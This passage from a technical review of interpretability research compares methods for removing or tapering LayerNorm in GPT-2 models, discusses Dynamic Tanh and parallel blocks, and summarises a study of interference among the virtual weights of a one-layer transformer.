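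The next table compares the two methods on the filtered Pile. The fully tapered models have no normalisation left, while the partly tapered ones keep only the final LayerNorm.

| Model | LayerNorm kept | Removed one at a time | Partly tapered | Fully tapered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.811 | 2.876 | 2.837 | 2.842 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.572 | 2.635 | 2.594 | 2.619 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.507 | 2.516 | 2.491 | 2.481 |
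| GPT-2 XL | 2.382 | 2.399 | 2.384 | 2.400 |

The fully tapered GPT-2 XL had a loss of 2.65 on the unfiltered Pile, so removing every normalisation doesn't have to cause the extreme failures described above.

Partial tapering is more stable than full tapering but less useful for analysis. It makes the virtual weights between components constant, but contributions to the logits still share a final scale that varies with the text, so direct logit attribution would still need to freeze that scale. Full tapering removes the final scale too.

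Kanavalau and colleagues also tapered models during pre-training, using eight-layer models with 1 million to 30 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. Partial tapering raised the loss by 0.7% to 1.5% and full tapering by 0.8% to 1.8%, after they excluded one failed run. They haven't shown that tapering works when pre-training models with billions of parameters.

### Replacing normalisation with another function

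*Transformers without Normalization* (2025) introduces Dynamic Tanh, which replaces each normalisation with the function $\tanh(\alpha x)$, where $\alpha$ is a learned number. The function is applied separately to every entry of the stream. The paper tests it on models ranging from computer vision to language.

Replacing normalisation with an elementwise $\tanh(\alpha x)$ makes attribution easier in one respect, because a component can no longer change the whole stream's scale, but it also makes contributions to a single entry non-additive. With $\alpha = 1$, an entry that receives 1 from each of two components becomes $\tanh(2) = 0.964$. Either component alone would give 0.762, so whichever is added second contributes only 0.202.

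An analyst could freeze the ratio of output to input, as with other nonlinear steps, but each entry would need its own frozen factor. The ratio between two components' contributions to a logit could therefore differ between prompts even if each component writes the same vector every time, which can't happen with RMSNorm. Removing normalisation doesn't necessarily make a model's output easier to attribute.

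*DaMN* (2026) goes further than Dynamic Tanh by removing normalisation entirely from image classification and image restoration models. The resulting models are faster than both the originals and the Dynamic Tanh versions.

### Parallel blocks

GPT-2 and the models trained on children's stories all have serial blocks. Baroni and colleagues say in their post that they adapted their code to Pythia, which has parallel blocks, but ran out of time to finish. In their April 2026 conference slides, they ask whether removal works "beyond GPT-2 XL (and Pythia)", so it is unclear whether they have since succeeded with Pythia.

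The equations don't require serial blocks. A parallel layer might be simpler to convert, since its attention and MLP already share a scale. But the larger GPT-2 models were unstable, so the method may not transfer easily.

### Whether the weights become readable

Constant virtual weights are useful only if people can tell which ones matter. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) tested whether they could do this for a one-layer transformer built without normalisation or biases. The model has 2.9 million parameters, a residual stream of width 256, four attention heads and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features plus an error term, and multiplied out every connection.

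These connections form six families. In the table, $W_E$ includes a vector for each token and each of the 1,024 positions, which makes 5,120 possible inputs. The sizes of the matrices determine the counts.

| Connection | Product | Virtual weights |
|---|---|---|
| Input to logits | $W_U W_E$ | 21 million |
| Input to features | $W_{\text{enc}} W_E$ | 21 million |
| Features to logits | $W_U W_{\text{dec}}$ | 17 million |
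| Input through a head to logits | $W_U W_{OV} W_E$ | 84 million |
| Input through a head to features | $W_{\text{enc}} W_{OV} W_E$ | 84 million |
| Input pairs to attention scores | $W_E^{\top} W_{QK} W_E$ | 105 million |

The total is about 331 million, more than 100 times the number of parameters in the model. (With a parallel block, the fifth family wouldn't exist.) These weights can't all vary independently. For example, the 16.8 million weights from tokens to logits come from only 2.1 million parameters. Training a useful connection can therefore create others as a side effect. Turner and colleagues use "interference" for virtual weights that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

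They give each weight two scores. Effectiveness estimates how much the weight changes the model's predictions:

$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}_p(a)\big]$$

Here $a$ lists the amounts that the weight adds to the logits at one position, and the variance weights each amount by the model's probability $p$ for the corresponding token. Adding 1 to the logit of a token with 50% probability gives a score of 0.125. Adding 3 to the logit of a token with 0.01% probability gives a score of only 0.00045, because the token remains very unlikely.

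A weight's helpfulness is the average increase in loss from removing it. Harmful weights have negative helpfulness, because removing them improves the predictions. Measuring helpfulness takes far more compute, so for most families the researchers calculated it only for samples of weights.

The model can complete "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E". The last token before the answer is "IN", and its largest virtual weight is to the logit for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight is harmful, but other contributions outweigh it, and its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the token's best weights. Ranking the weights by effectiveness puts "T" first and "E" second, both plausible continuations in capital letters.

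Large weights can be helpful or misleading. A feature for Chinese text has its largest weights to the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and these weights are helpful. But a feature for the endings of French and other European words has its largest weights to pieces of Arabic script, and these weights are useless or harmful.

Another feature, which detects line breaks in computer code, shows that even an effective weight can be hard to understand alone. Its largest positive input weights come from token positions, but a second contribution from positions, through attention, almost exactly cancels them. Attention to surrounding code provides most of the input that activates the feature. Direct weights from other kinds of blank space are strongly negative, which stops the feature from responding to that space.

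Across the whole model, the most effective weights are helpful, and in each family they are at least ten times as effective as any harmful weight in the sample. Moderately effective weights include both helpful and harmful ones.

Turner and colleagues then removed the least effective weights. Removing 70% raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. The remaining 15% is still about 50 million of the original 331 million weights. In a random sample, 47.6% of weights had a positive average helpfulness, although many were not clearly different from zero statistically. Counting only the clear cases, a one-layer model still has tens of millions of helpful weights.

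A less strict standard gives a smaller number. The researchers estimate that 2.43% of the weights, or about 8 million, account for 90% of the total helpfulness, and that 13.6%, or about 45 million, account for 99%. These estimates add up the effects of removing weights one at a time, so removing many together could do more damage.

Interference therefore remains a serious problem even without normalisation, which suggests that removing LayerNorm from a large model wouldn't make its global weights readable either. Turner and colleagues doubt that a better score would help much, since so many weights are helpful. They think better units might help, such as tokens grouped by language or part of speech. Some of their transcoder's features still respond to several unrelated things, and the model's loss was still falling when training stopped, so the exact proportions may not apply to other models.

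### Using a retrained model as a proxy

Studying a model trained without normalisation teaches us only about that model. A copy of GPT-2 with LayerNorm removed is meant to be more useful, but it is also a different model, so its weights may no longer explain what the original does.

Heimersheim accepts this and doesn't expect the internal mechanisms to be identical. The aim is a model almost as good as GPT-2 but easier to interpret. Researchers mostly study GPT-2 to learn how language models work in general, so on this view an exact match is unnecessary. Heimersheim was unsure about the separate question of whether to remove LayerNorm from a production model before interpreting it.

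Some evidence suggests that the copies stay close to the originals. Baroni and colleagues found the same leading confidence neurons in both. Attribution patching also gave very similar patterns across layers and positions on the IOI task, although it was no more accurate without LayerNorm. Neither result shows that the same heads and neurons work together in the same way. Repeating a full circuit analysis on both models would be a stronger test.

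The copy is a poor proxy for studying confidence or the first token, because removing normalisation is known to change both. For a task such as IOI, a researcher could use the copy's exact direct effects to find likely components, then patch those components in the original GPT-2. A mechanism that fails the patching test may still exist, but only in the copy.

The data and compute required are also an obstacle for larger models. Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 XL took about 1% of the data and compute used in its original training. Baroni and colleagues estimate that the data needed grows more slowly than the number of parameters and the compute grows much faster, but they have too few models to be confident of either trend.
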